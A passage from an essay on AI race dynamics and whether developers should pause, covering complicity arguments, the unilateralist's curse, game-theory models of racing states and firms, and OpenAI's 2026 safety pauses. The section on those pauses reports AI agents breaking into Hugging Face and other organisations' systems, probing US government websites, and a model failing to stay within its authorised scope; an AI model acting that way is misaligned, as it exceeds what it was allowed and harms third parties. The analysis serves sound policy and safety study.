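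She also argued that short delays are valuable. A year gives safety researchers more time, and it gives governments and public opinion a chance to change, which could lead to further delay. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and very pessimistic writer on AI risk, drew the opposite conclusion from similar arithmetic. In a passage that Grace quotes, he wrote that if DeepMind and Anthropic both backed off, Facebook's AI laboratory would destroy the world perhaps a year later, which in effect puts the lead at one year. The two disagree about how much a year matters. It matters little if making AI safe takes decades, but a great deal if researchers or diplomats are close to something that would help. At the 2026 pace of development, one firm's exit might delay advanced AI by weeks. Seven extra weeks for a thousand safety researchers would amount to about 135 years of work, which is useful but small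 next to the difficulty of the problem as Yudkowsky sees it.

Grace answers the fear of worse rivals most directly with a simple model in which slowing down is right even though the rival is less trustworthy. In her example, an AI built without safety work has a 7% chance of causing doom and a further 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future. The rival puts all its effort into speed. If you do the same, you have an even chance of winning, but if you put all your effort into safety, you are certain to lose. Even with a safe AI, the rival has a 5% chance of wasting the opportunity, while you would always use it well. The rival gets half the benefit of your safety work.

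On these figures, safety is a better choice than speed. If getting halfway to full safety halves the two dangers, their total falls from 14% to 7%, while letting the rival win every time instead of half the time adds at most 2.5 percentage points of wasted opportunity. This depends heavily on the rival using your safety work. If it ignored all of it, the dangers would stay at 14% even though you had given up the lead. The model is therefore a much stronger argument for moving staff from capability to safety and publishing what they find than for simply closing.

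Some objections to slowing down concern timing. Safety research may work better on more advanced systems, so a company with a short lead might do better to save its pause until the danger is closer. Grace accepts that this is plausible, and it has some force for a single firm, which can use up its lead only once. Others worry that chips would keep improving during a pause and allow a sudden jump in capability when training resumed. This is a more serious problem for a general halt than for one company's pause, because that company's rivals would keep using new chips as they arrived, leaving less room for a sudden jump.

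Grace also responded to a complaint listed by the blogger Scott Alexander, that campaigning for slower progress betrays AI researchers who are friends of the safety community. She replied that the researchers probably don't want to destroy the world either, and that they have no moral right to endanger it. Her reply doesn't address another worry on Alexander's list, that criticism would mostly discourage the friendliest and most careful companies and let reckless ones build advanced AI first.

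### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI provided a small test of what happens when one company slows down. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, it halted research-cluster work in which frontier models could run code or reach the internet, then restarted that work task by task. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release.

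On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI's rules require stronger safeguards for models with such abilities, even during development. The company delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra had reached the critical level. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) called the delay the first time the company had paused any part of development over safety.

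OpenAI reported that its restraint was expensive and delayed its research, and estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. But the two-week pause was much shorter than a typical lead over rivals, and smaller training runs continued. Even if rivals had made no progress, the August pause could have delayed the frontier by only a few weeks. OpenAI used the time to repair its own security, which was worth doing regardless of what its competitors did.

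In a broader pause in September, OpenAI stopped training its latest models after its agents had probed US government websites, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026). The company said it would resume once it was confident it had additional safeguards. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), citing a Wall Street Journal story, reports that OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in tests.

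Rivals did not stop. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September (Reuters, *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5*), and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September (9to5Google, *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model*). But companies finish most of the work on a model before they announce it, so these launches are poor evidence about training in September. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside hacking tests and paused riskier training environments for several weeks. However, its own models had also broken into other organisations' systems, so it had reason to do this whether or not OpenAI paused.

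Evidence from October gives a better idea of how long one company can keep a dangerous ability out of general use. On 16 October, Lee and Barry reported that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the best open model at hacking, with scores similar to those of closed models six to seven months earlier. The finding is listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. About two weeks later, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, at about $1,000 each, before users had received the update.

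If open models' lag in hacking ability stays the same, one could match the Astra of September 2026 around March or April 2027. OpenAI's limits on who may use Astra's most advanced hacking abilities would not apply to that model, but they give software companies and other defenders some months to find and fix weaknesses. That is a real benefit even though the ability will probably spread.

### "It makes no difference whether I do it"

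Even if one builder's refusal did not change the outcome, taking part could still be wrong. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the excuse that one person's refusal makes no difference in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). In one example, a scientist takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if nobody did the research, but points out that someone else would take the job if he turned it down.

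Glover distinguished this from cases in which a person's contribution seems too small to matter. In his best-known example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village and each takes one villager's lunch. They feel guilty, so the next time each bandit takes one bean from every bowl of a hundred. No villager could notice the loss of a single bean, but the villagers go as hungry as before. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for a share of the harm, even though nobody can perceive the effect of what he alone did.

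The bean example counts against an engineer's claim that one person's work on a huge model is negligible. It doesn't settle the case of the weapons scientist, because the total harm in that case is the same whoever does the job. Glover was more willing to let consequences decide such cases, but consequences include side effects. Refusing the job may encourage others to refuse, and taking it may make the work look respectable.

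Bernard Williams had described a harder version in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). George, a chemist who badly needs work, is offered a job in a weapons laboratory. He opposes the research, but if he refuses, the job will go to a man who will pursue it with more zeal. Williams thought that a theory concerned only with outcomes requires George to accept, and objected that it leaves no proper place for the commitments he lives by. Someone who refuses to build superintelligence may feel as George does. Williams gives that person a reason to refuse, but if they would die in the resulting disaster, they might reasonably care more about the outcome than about integrity like George's.

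The British philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that it is a mistake to consider only the effects of one's own act. Suppose two people shoot a man at the same moment and either bullet would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway. Parfit held that an act which harms nobody by itself can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. The group that together causes the harm is the smallest one whose members would have prevented it if they had all acted differently.

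If three firms each release a system that is enough on its own to cause a disaster, no single firm could have prevented the disaster by holding back, but all three together could have. On Parfit's view, none of them can therefore excuse itself by pointing to the others. The principle applies less clearly when the others have done nothing yet and would step in only if the first withdrew, like the other candidates for the weapons scientist's job. Several firms are already building at the frontier, so they are more like the two shooters.

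Parfit did account for replaceability. In one of his examples, it takes four people to save a hundred trapped miners, and a fifth is ready to replace any of them. A rescuer who could save ten other people elsewhere should go, because the miners will survive either way. The same reasoning can turn the builder's excuse into a reason to leave. If a talented researcher really is easy to replace at an AI company, little is lost when they leave, and they may do much good elsewhere.

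He also warned against ignoring small chances when the stakes are very high. If a company's exit lowered the probability of human extinction by one in a million, it would save an expected 8,000 lives in a population of eight billion. If leaving instead raised the probability by that amount, the expected loss of 8,000 lives would be an equally strong reason to stay.

### The unilateralist's curse

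Most builders would deny that they are taking part in a harm, because they think advanced AI will do more good than damage. Even if they are all sincere and trying to do what is best for everyone, they may go ahead too often, according to *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016). When any one of several actors can take a step alone, the decision falls to whoever values the step most, and that actor has often overestimated its value. The paper calls this the unilateralist's curse.

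Auctions have a similar problem, the winner's curse. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) explains that the winning bidder may have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less.

Imagine a step whose true value is −1, so that it does more harm than good. Each actor estimates the value with a random error, drawn from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. An actor takes the step if its estimate is above zero, which requires an error greater than +1. The probability of such an error is

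*p* = 1 − Φ(1) ≈ 0.16,

where Φ(1) is the share of a normal distribution that lies less than one standard deviation above the mean. If *N* actors judge independently, the probability that at least one goes ahead is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

| Actors able to take the step | Chance that at least one takes it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 5 | 58% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 20 | 97% |

With five actors, the chance that at least one takes the harmful step is 58%, even though each would decide correctly 84% of the time. If one of the five drops out, the chance falls only to 50%.

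Bostrom and colleagues describe the case of the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who realised in 1939 that splitting uranium might produce an enormous explosion and at first resolved to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared a German bomb and told colleagues, which set off Britain's atomic bomb project. He later left the American-led Manhattan Project after deciding that he had overestimated the German threat, but his departure did not stop the work he had helped start, and the others completed the bomb without him. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that people still dispute whether his disclosure did more harm than good.

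"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" suggests that each actor should correct for the curse by asking what the step is probably worth if everyone else has rejected it. In one version of the paper's model, each of two actors should proceed only if its own estimate exceeds 0.54, and each of four only if its estimate exceeds 1. The actors could also agree to abide by a majority vote. If five independent judges voted on a step with a true value of −1, a majority would approve it only 3% of the time.

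But builders read the same research, hire from the same universities and face similar commercial pressure, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. If half of the variance of each actor's error comes from a source they all share, the chance that at least one of five goes ahead falls from 58% to about 41%. If they all make exactly the same error, it falls to 16%, because the five then decide as one. Correlation therefore weakens the curse, but it also makes a majority vote less effective as a remedy. When everyone makes the same error, the vote approves the harmful step 16% of the time instead of 3%. Commercial pressure could easily give builders a shared bias towards optimism, which would make the harmful step more likely.

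The result of a vote also depends on who gets to vote. Bostrom and colleagues point out that some people are unable to take an action only because they decided long ago that it was a bad idea. A poll of companies able to build superintelligence would leave out everyone who had abstained for that reason, which would bias the result towards building.

The model doesn't describe the AI industry exactly. Companies also want profit, which gives them a reason to build even when they haven't made an honest error. The model also assumes that a step has the same value whoever takes it. Anthropic's case for staying at the frontier depends on rejecting that assumption, because it holds that a system could be good for the world if a careful builder makes it and bad if a careless one does.

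*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that people who act without permission have often done good. Bostrom and colleagues had conceded that history might not support their advice, citing Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against it. They reply that people may remember the successes of mavericks better than the failures, and that past societies may have been so deferential that some extra defiance helped. Experiment and dissent also teach people most when they can recover from the failures, and it would be harder to recover from an escaped superintelligence than from a leaked document.

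The curse also works in reverse when any one actor can block a good step. Suppose a step is truly worth +1 and goes ahead only if all five actors approve. Each actor has a 16% chance of rejecting it, so there is a 58% chance that at least one will veto it. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of treaties that take effect only when every signatory has ratified them.

Abstainers have no such veto over building, because one optimistic company can push the frontier forward even if all the others think it shouldn't. An agreement to stop also fails if it needs every builder's consent and one refuses. With errors of the size in these examples, five builders who weighed both decisions honestly would more often than not take a harmful step and reject a useful agreement.

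## When stopping is in a state's own interest

An agreement that needs every builder's consent is much easier to reach if each builder would be better off stopping. Sceptics of a moratorium usually assume that no state would benefit from stopping, because they see the race as a prisoner's dilemma. Whether they are right depends mainly on how much the winner would gain and how bad a loss of control would be. Game theorists have tried to work out how large the gain and the harm must be to change a state's choice.

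### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models several teams competing to build the first advanced AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of succeeding and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

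The model also includes enmity, which measures how much a team minds losing. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't care who wins. At 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The paper's formulas give the following chances of disaster when enmity is 1 and each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 2. On that scale, the largest possible difference in capability counts for twice as much as dropping every precaution.

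| What teams know | 2 teams | 5 teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams raise the risk because a team that skimps on safety causes a disaster only if it wins. With five teams, each is less likely to win, so skimping adds less to its own chance of causing a disaster, while the extra speed helps it as much as before.

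Knowledge of others' capabilities is dangerous because a leader that sees a rival close behind drops precautions to stay ahead. If enmity is 1 and the leader's capability is 0.3 higher than the runner-up's, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster. Halving enmity lowers the 42% in the table to 23%.

Neither pattern always holds. If teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal, adding teams can make the race safer. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to beat many rivals than to beat one. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can also hinder the trust an agreement needs, an effect the model leaves out. In Fudenberg and Koh's newer model of two firms, hidden capabilities likewise make pacing harder to sustain (*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, 2026).

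In this model, a disaster is never worse for a team than losing to its most hated rival. That is a strange assumption if the disaster could be human extinction.

### A race in which states can pause

Roussel and colleagues dropped that assumption in their paper of May 2026, a preprint that has not undergone peer review. Two states, a leader and a laggard, each choose once between racing and pausing. Five quantities determine what happens:

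- The capability gap, Δ, is the leader's advantage in such things as computing power, research and wealth. At 0 the states are equal.
- The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0 to 1. Winning safely is worth 1 and losing safely is worth 1 − *W*, so at *W* = 1 the winner takes everything.
- The cost of uncontrolled AI, *C*, falls on both states. A catastrophe is worth −*C* to each of them, whoever caused it.
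- Uncertainty, σ, measures how loosely capability determines the winner. When it is small, even a slight advantage is nearly decisive.
- The safety level, *s*, is the probability that the winner's system stays under control. It is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races.

A state that races against a pausing rival gains 0.15 in effective capability, equal to the safety it gives up. The leader's chance of winning is

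*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(Δ + *b*)/σ)),

where *b* is 0.15 if only the leader races, −0.15 if only the laggard races, and 0 if both make the same choice.

Each state has two thresholds. Above the first, it pauses if its rival pauses. Above the second, it pauses even if its rival races. Let *q* be a state's chance of losing when both make the same choice, and let *B* = (1 − *s*)/σ. The thresholds are then

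*C* = *W*(1 − e^(−*B*))*q*/(1 − *s*) − 1 if the rival pauses, and

*C* = *sW*(e^*B* − 1)*q*/(1 − *s*) − 1 if the rival races.

The leader and the laggard have different values of *q*, so there are four thresholds. Roussel and colleagues plot them. The numbers below come from evaluating these formulas at *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1.

### Equal rivals

When two equal states both pause, each wins half the time and expects a payoff of 0.5. If one races while the other pauses, the racer wins 82% of the time, and each win is worth 0.85 − 0.15*C* on average. Racing loses its advantage when *C* reaches about 1.6, because the racer's expected payoff, 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*), then falls to 0.5.

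A state whose rival is already racing needs a stronger reason to pause. Pausing would cut its chance of winning from 50% to 18%, and the rival would probably still win and expose both states to the 15% risk. Pausing is worthwhile only if *C* is above about 8.9.

| Cost of catastrophe, *C* | Stable outcomes | Name in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.6 | Both race | Preemption |
| 1.6 to 8.9 | Both pause, or both race | Trust |
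| Above 8.9 | Both pause | Safe Harmony |

These values of *C* are easier to interpret as gambles. With *W* = 1, a state whose *C* is 1.6 would accept up to a 39% chance of catastrophe to have a chance of winning rather than face certain defeat. A state whose *C* is 8.9 would accept only about 10%. A government that prefers defeat to a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe does not seem especially timid, so an ordinary fear of extinction could be enough to meet even the higher threshold.

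In the middle range, states face a trust dilemma, and how much trust they need in order to pause depends heavily on *C*. At *C* = 2, a state should pause only if it is at least 79% confident that its rival will pause too. At *C* = 5, 20% is enough. Katzke and Futerman's illustrative payoffs, which require only 11%, are therefore near the most favourable end of the range.

A smaller prize also makes pausing easier. If *W* falls from 1 to 0.7, the two thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. Doubling σ to 0.2 lowers them to about 0.8 and 2.2, because a little extra speed then has little effect on who wins. Roussel and colleagues interpret σ as uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence at all. That doesn't quite fit the formula, in which the two states' chances of winning always add up to 100%.

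### When one state is ahead

Now suppose the leader has an advantage of 0.2, which gives it an 88% chance of winning if both states make the same choice.

| Cost of catastrophe, *C* | Stable outcome | Name in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.35 | Both race | Preemption |
| 1.35 to 3.56 | Leader pauses, laggard races | Subversion |
| Above 3.56 | Both pause | Safe Harmony |

At *C* = 2, the leader pauses whether or not the laggard races. It takes the precautions because it still wins 62% of the time with them. The laggard races because this raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%, which outweighs the extra danger. A catastrophe requires the laggard to win and its system to fail, so the risk is 0.38 × 0.15, or about 5.7%. If both states raced, the risk would be 15%.

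How much one state's restraint helps depends on which state it is:

| Who pauses | Risk if the states are equal | Risk if the leader is 0.2 ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 15% | 15% |
| Only the laggard | 12.3% | 14.6% |
| Only the leader | 12.3% | 5.7% |
| Both | 0% | 0% |

A laggard that pauses alone makes almost no difference, because the leader was likely to win anyway. A leader that pauses alone removes more than half the risk, though both states still face the rest. Even below *C* = 1.35, the leader races only because the laggard does, and it would pause at any positive *C* if it could count on the laggard to pause too.

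The leader can also give the laggard a reason to pause by offering to share the gains from winning. At *C* = 2, the laggard would pause if *W* were below about 0.66, so a credible promise to give the laggard about a third of the value of winning would prevent catastrophe in this model. But the leader would have to keep that promise after winning, when the laggard might have no way to enforce it.

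People who fall behind seem to take more risks. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the game would end. Unsafe development was faster and paid more immediately, but it added to a risk that could reach 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The paper attributes unsafe choices partly to early habits, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind, not just to a taste for risk. However, the risk fell only on the person who took it, so the experiment provides little evidence of how people treat dangers they share with a rival.

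### Pausing is not the same as never building

In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state that "pauses" keeps developing superintelligence, but with maximum safety, and one state always wins. If the leader gave up entirely, the laggard would be certain to win, and the risk would rise from 5.7% back to 15%. Pausing lowers the risk only because the leader may still finish first with a safe system. The model therefore supports careful development more directly than it supports a permanent ban.

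Changing the payoffs shows roughly what would happen if states could refuse to build at all. In this version, each state keeps the status quo if neither builds, and *v* is the value of the status quo on a scale from 0 for safe defeat to 1 for safe victory. A state that builds alone is certain to win but has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, so its expected payoff is 0.85 − 0.15*C*, or 0.55 when *C* = 2. If *v* is above 0.55 for both states, each has reason not to build as long as it expects the other to hold back.

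If one of them built, the other would gain nothing by refusing. The risk would be 15% either way, and the state that refused would give up its chance of winning. Unlike maximum safety, abstaining never becomes the best reply to a racing rival in this version, however high *C* is.

The model also assumes that pausing makes development completely safe. If nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, a pausing state might still build a dangerous one later.

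### Where the 15% comes from

Roussel and colleagues base the 15% risk from racing on surveys of AI researchers. They note that median estimates of the chance of human extinction are often around 5%, but that between 38% and 51.4% of more than 2,700 researchers gave at least a 10% chance to catastrophic outcomes. An earlier survey put the total chance of "bad or extremely bad" outcomes at 31%. The 15% lies between these figures but isn't calculated from them. The surveys covered the danger of advanced AI in general, whereas the figure in the model should cover only the extra danger that comes from racing instead of taking full precautions.

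With equal rivals and a 5% risk, the two thresholds would be about 2.9 and 5.2. With a 30% risk, they would be about 0.6 and 21. Greater danger makes two states that trust each other more willing to pause, but it makes a state that distrusts its rival more determined to race. The second effect follows from the model's rule that each unit of safety a state gives up adds a unit of capability, so more reckless racers are also faster. In reality, some precautions may slow development very little.

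The two-player, one-move game also leaves out a good deal. Armstrong and colleagues' results suggest that mutual restraint would be harder if other competitors matter. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 study that found 72 programmes aiming at artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Few of the 72 could afford to compete at the frontier, though.

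With only a single move, neither state can watch the other and respond. In reality, the leading state could pause and resume if its rival came too close. The losing state might also build its own superintelligence, which would create a second risk of catastrophe after the race was supposedly over. States also aren't single decision-makers. An American president who faces an election within four years may care more about the next year's economy than about a danger that could arrive under a successor.

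### When one side's restraint buys no safety

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) analysed a similar choice in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper for RAND, an American policy research organisation. Two countries with identical payoffs each develop AGI at either a baseline or an accelerated pace, and one gets there first. The first receives *A* and the second receives *B*. If either accelerates, both lose *c*. A country at the baseline pace has a chance *x*, below one half, of beating an accelerating rival.

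If the rival keeps to the baseline, accelerating raises a country's expected payoff by (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) and costs it *c*. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if the gain exceeds the cost, and in a trust dilemma, which the paper calls a coordination game, if the cost is larger.

Suppose *A* = 100, *B* = 40 and *x* = 0.3, so that a country gains 12, before the cost *c*, by accelerating against a cautious rival. If *c* is 10, both countries accelerate and end up with 60 each, although they would have had 70 each if both had been cautious. If *c* is 15, neither has reason to accelerate first. But if one expects the other to accelerate, it would get 58 − *c* from caution and 70 − *c* from acceleration. Because *c* is subtracted from both, the country accelerates even if *c* is enormous.

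This differs from Roussel and colleagues' result, in which a sufficiently frightened state pauses whatever its rival does. In their model, the danger comes only from the winner's system, so a cautious state reduces the risk whenever it wins. In the RAND model, one reckless country brings the full harm on both, whichever wins. That assumption fits dangers that arise during the race, such as an accident in testing or a war between the rivals, while Roussel and colleagues' assumption fits the danger that the first superintelligence escapes control. Since both dangers are possible, unilateral restraint probably reduces the risk, but by less than Roussel and colleagues' model implies.

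Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose repeatedly, with AGI arriving in any round with probability 1 − *p*. Until then, each country earns an interim return from ordinary progress in AI. Mutual caution is stable if

((1 − *p*)/*p*) × ((0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*) < *R*,

where *R* is how much more a country earns per round from the baseline than from accelerating alone. In the example with *c* = 10, the gain from racing is 2 after subtracting the cost. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, an *R* of about 0.22 is enough to prevent racing. If the chance is 50%, *R* must exceed 2. Restraint is therefore easier to sustain while AGI seems far off. But *R* may well be negative, because the country with better models can sell them, and caution would then need a correspondingly larger *c*.

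Two countries could also agree that if one accelerates, the other will accelerate permanently. This threat works best when both expect to keep facing this choice for a long time and both benefit more from mutual caution than from mutual acceleration. It weakens as AGI approaches, because a country that expects to win soon has little reason to fear later punishment. It also requires verification, since each side must be able to detect whether the other has accelerated.

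In another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) found a still worse outcome in a one-move game between the United States and China. Cooperation would produce the most economic growth, but each side does better by sabotaging the other, so both choose sabotage.

### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for racing in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He compared the military advantage from superintelligence to that from nuclear weapons, and wrote that "those who have it will wield complete dominance over those who don't". He thought China could still build superintelligence first, and that the survival of the free world was at stake.

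*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out the case for racing before arguing against it. The case rests on four assumptions: someone can build AGI soon, a state with sole control of it would have the power to dominate all others, a state's security depends on who gets that power, and a rival is already racing or probably will. If all four are true, a state that holds back depends on its rival's restraint to stay independent.

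Supporters of racing can take the danger of losing control of AI seriously. Aschenbrenner argued that a comfortable lead would give the United States time to work on safety at the critical moment, whereas a lead of a month or two would force it to rush. Safety researchers may also need frontier models to study and to use as assistants, so slower capability progress might slow safety research too. And if AI will cure diseases and make people much richer, every year of delay postpones those benefits.

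These ideas have had influential supporters. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in 2024 that democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called it "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race".

In Roussel and colleagues' terms, people who argue this way believe *W* is close to 1 and *C* is low, because they consider subordination to a hostile power nearly as bad as a catastrophe. Roussel and colleagues reply that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI. Their evidence includes President Biden's October 2023 order, which required AI developers to share safety test results, and the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in Britain the following month. But Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. Fear of losing control also isn't enough to make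 *C* high, since a government can fear losing to China even more.

### Does a race defeat its own purpose?

Katzke and Futerman accept the premise that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and argue that this makes racing self-defeating. To be decisive, the advantage would have to overcome nuclear deterrence. China and Russia would therefore have reason to treat an American project as a threat to their existence and to attack it before it was finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional missile strikes on data centres and chip factories.

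They consider three ways the United States might avoid such an attack. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then they wouldn't be racing, and the United States wouldn't need to race either. The project might stay secret, but that is unlikely for something so large. Or the rivals might expect to win, but then the race would be close, and the United States wouldn't have the lead that Aschenbrenner wanted to use for safety.

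China could shrink the American lead by stealing the research, as Soviet spies stole secrets from the Manhattan Project. But if the United States made theft impossible, China would have more reason to attack.

The same premise makes loss of control more dangerous, because a system able to defeat the strongest armies could also defeat its owner. It probably makes loss of control more likely too. A decisive lead requires AI to improve very suddenly, because otherwise rivals would have time to catch up or intervene. Such sudden improvement would also leave little time to adapt the methods that keep AI under control.

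Even a superintelligence under human control might destroy the democracy it was supposed to protect. Whoever commanded it would have as great an advantage over other Americans as over foreign armies, which would make a coup far easier.

The argument about war is probably the strongest of these, but attacking American data centres would risk nuclear retaliation, so Beijing might decide to compete and hope for the best instead. Katzke and Futerman reply that a state might prefer a limited war to permanent subordination. They cite a war game about an AI race in which the states that were behind regularly resorted to direct military conflict, though players in a game don't face the consequences of a real war. The argument about coups is weaker as a claim about self-interest. Citizens would lose from such a concentration of power, but a leader who expected to hold that power might not mind, especially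 in a country that is already authoritarian.

Katzke and Futerman's conclusion also depends on mutual restraint meaning that neither state builds superintelligence. They assume that states treat being at a rival's mercy as the worst outcome, equal to extinction. In Roussel and colleagues' model with *W* = 1, that assumption would make *C* equal to 0, and equal rivals would race. Katzke and Futerman get a trust dilemma instead because neither state ends up at the other's mercy if both hold back. Their case therefore applies to an agreement not to build superintelligence, and would be much weaker for an agreement that only slowed the race, since someone would still win.

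### How decisive the prize would be

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn of the dangers of racing and also dispute how much the winner would gain. If AI improves gradually, a slightly better system may not be enough to dominate other states, though people who favour racing often imagine a threshold beyond which one state dominates all the others. In their illustration, a state at capability level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one only a level behind. Military power also depends on having large numbers of weapons, and a better drone still takes time to manufacture in quantity after it has been designed.

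A large lead would be hard to keep. Companies find it increasingly expensive to push the frontier forward, while followers can train on a leader's outputs or steal its model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where only level five protects against the best-equipped state attackers. Chinese models lag by seven months on average, which also seems too short for domination if progress is gradual. But if AI systems begin to improve themselves rapidly, seven months could become a huge gap in capability. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that whether this would happen is an open question, and it may be the most important one in the argument about racing.

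They also doubt that technical safety research could make a race safe. Tests that reveal a dangerous model are useful only if its developer can then stop, and racing discourages stopping. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaces it. Even a perfectly obedient AI would not prevent its owner from misusing it or a frightened rival from starting a war. Faster AI systems also cannot do much to speed up a treaty negotiation or a legislature's debate.

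These dangers alone don't free states from a prisoner's dilemma. In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's illustrative payoffs, mutual restraint is worth 3 to each state, racing alone is worth 4, and being the only one to hold back is worth 0. The dangers lower the value of mutual racing from 2 to 1, but racing is still the better reply to a racing rival, because holding back is worth 0. For the game to change, racing alone would have to be worth less than 3. It could be if winning brings no lasting dominance or if the winner is likely to lose control.

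Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave open whether a state should race if it is certain that its rival will. They consider such certainty implausible and point out that a state's own conduct affects what its rival does. An American project modelled on the Manhattan Project might persuade China to start the race that the project was supposed to win.

Together, their doubts and Katzke and Futerman's argument weaken the case for racing whether or not superintelligence is decisive. If it is, racing risks war and makes loss of control more dangerous. If it isn't, losing the race is bad but survivable, so there is less reason to take such risks. But there are still ordinary economic reasons to develop better AI. Katzke and Futerman's view that states can compete without racing to superintelligence assumes that a superintelligence project would look quite different from civilian AI. That is hard to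 reconcile with an industry in which companies sell their most capable models to the public and use the revenue to train the next ones. Commercial competition could bring a country close to superintelligence without its government deciding to race.

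## When rival firms can slow down together

Companies can race even if their governments would rather they didn't, but a disaster that destroyed the AI industry would end their profits too, which gives them a selfish reason to slow down. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would join it. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote both men in *Racing to Ruin* and ask what makes such coordination difficult.

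Fudenberg and Koh returned to the question that September, after Amodei had called on the industry to slow down enough for safety work to keep up. Their paper, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), works out when two firms that care only about profit would do this without a government forcing them. Unlike the states in models where each side moves only once, these firms can change speed at any moment and respond to each other.

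### Speed, safety and profit

Each firm chooses a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). Its capability is the total of its past progress. A safety threshold marks how much capability current safety research and institutions can handle. The threshold rises at a fixed speed *g*, more than 0 but less than 1. If *g* is 0.5, the threshold rises half as fast as a racing firm's capability.

There is no danger while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can happen at any time, and the risk stays the same or grows as the frontier advances. Even during a pause, existing systems remain dangerous until safety catches up. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, whichever firm caused it.

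Two quantities describe the competition. The first, α, is the rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own capability. The second, β, is the rate at which its profit shrinks as its rival's capability grows. A firm with capability *A* whose rival has capability *B* earns profit at the rate

e^(α*A* − β*B*).

Fudenberg and Koh assume that α is larger than β, so both firms earn more when they advance together. Firms also value future profits less than present ones, at a discount rate *r*.

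The effective hazard, *h*, summarises how dangerous a race is. If the risk is the same everywhere above the threshold, *h* is the rate at which disasters occur. If the risk grows with distance above the threshold, *h* is the constant rate that would make a race starting at the threshold worth as much to the firms as it is under the growing risk. At a constant rate of 0.9, the chance of disaster within one unit of time is 59%.

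### Three levels of danger

Suppose two equally capable firms are exactly at the safety threshold. If both race, their profits grow at the rate α − β, but they face the hazard *h*. Slowing together to speed *g* removes the hazard but reduces each firm's growth rate to *g*(α − β). It is therefore worthwhile if *h* is at least as large as the lost growth, (1 − *g*)(α − β).

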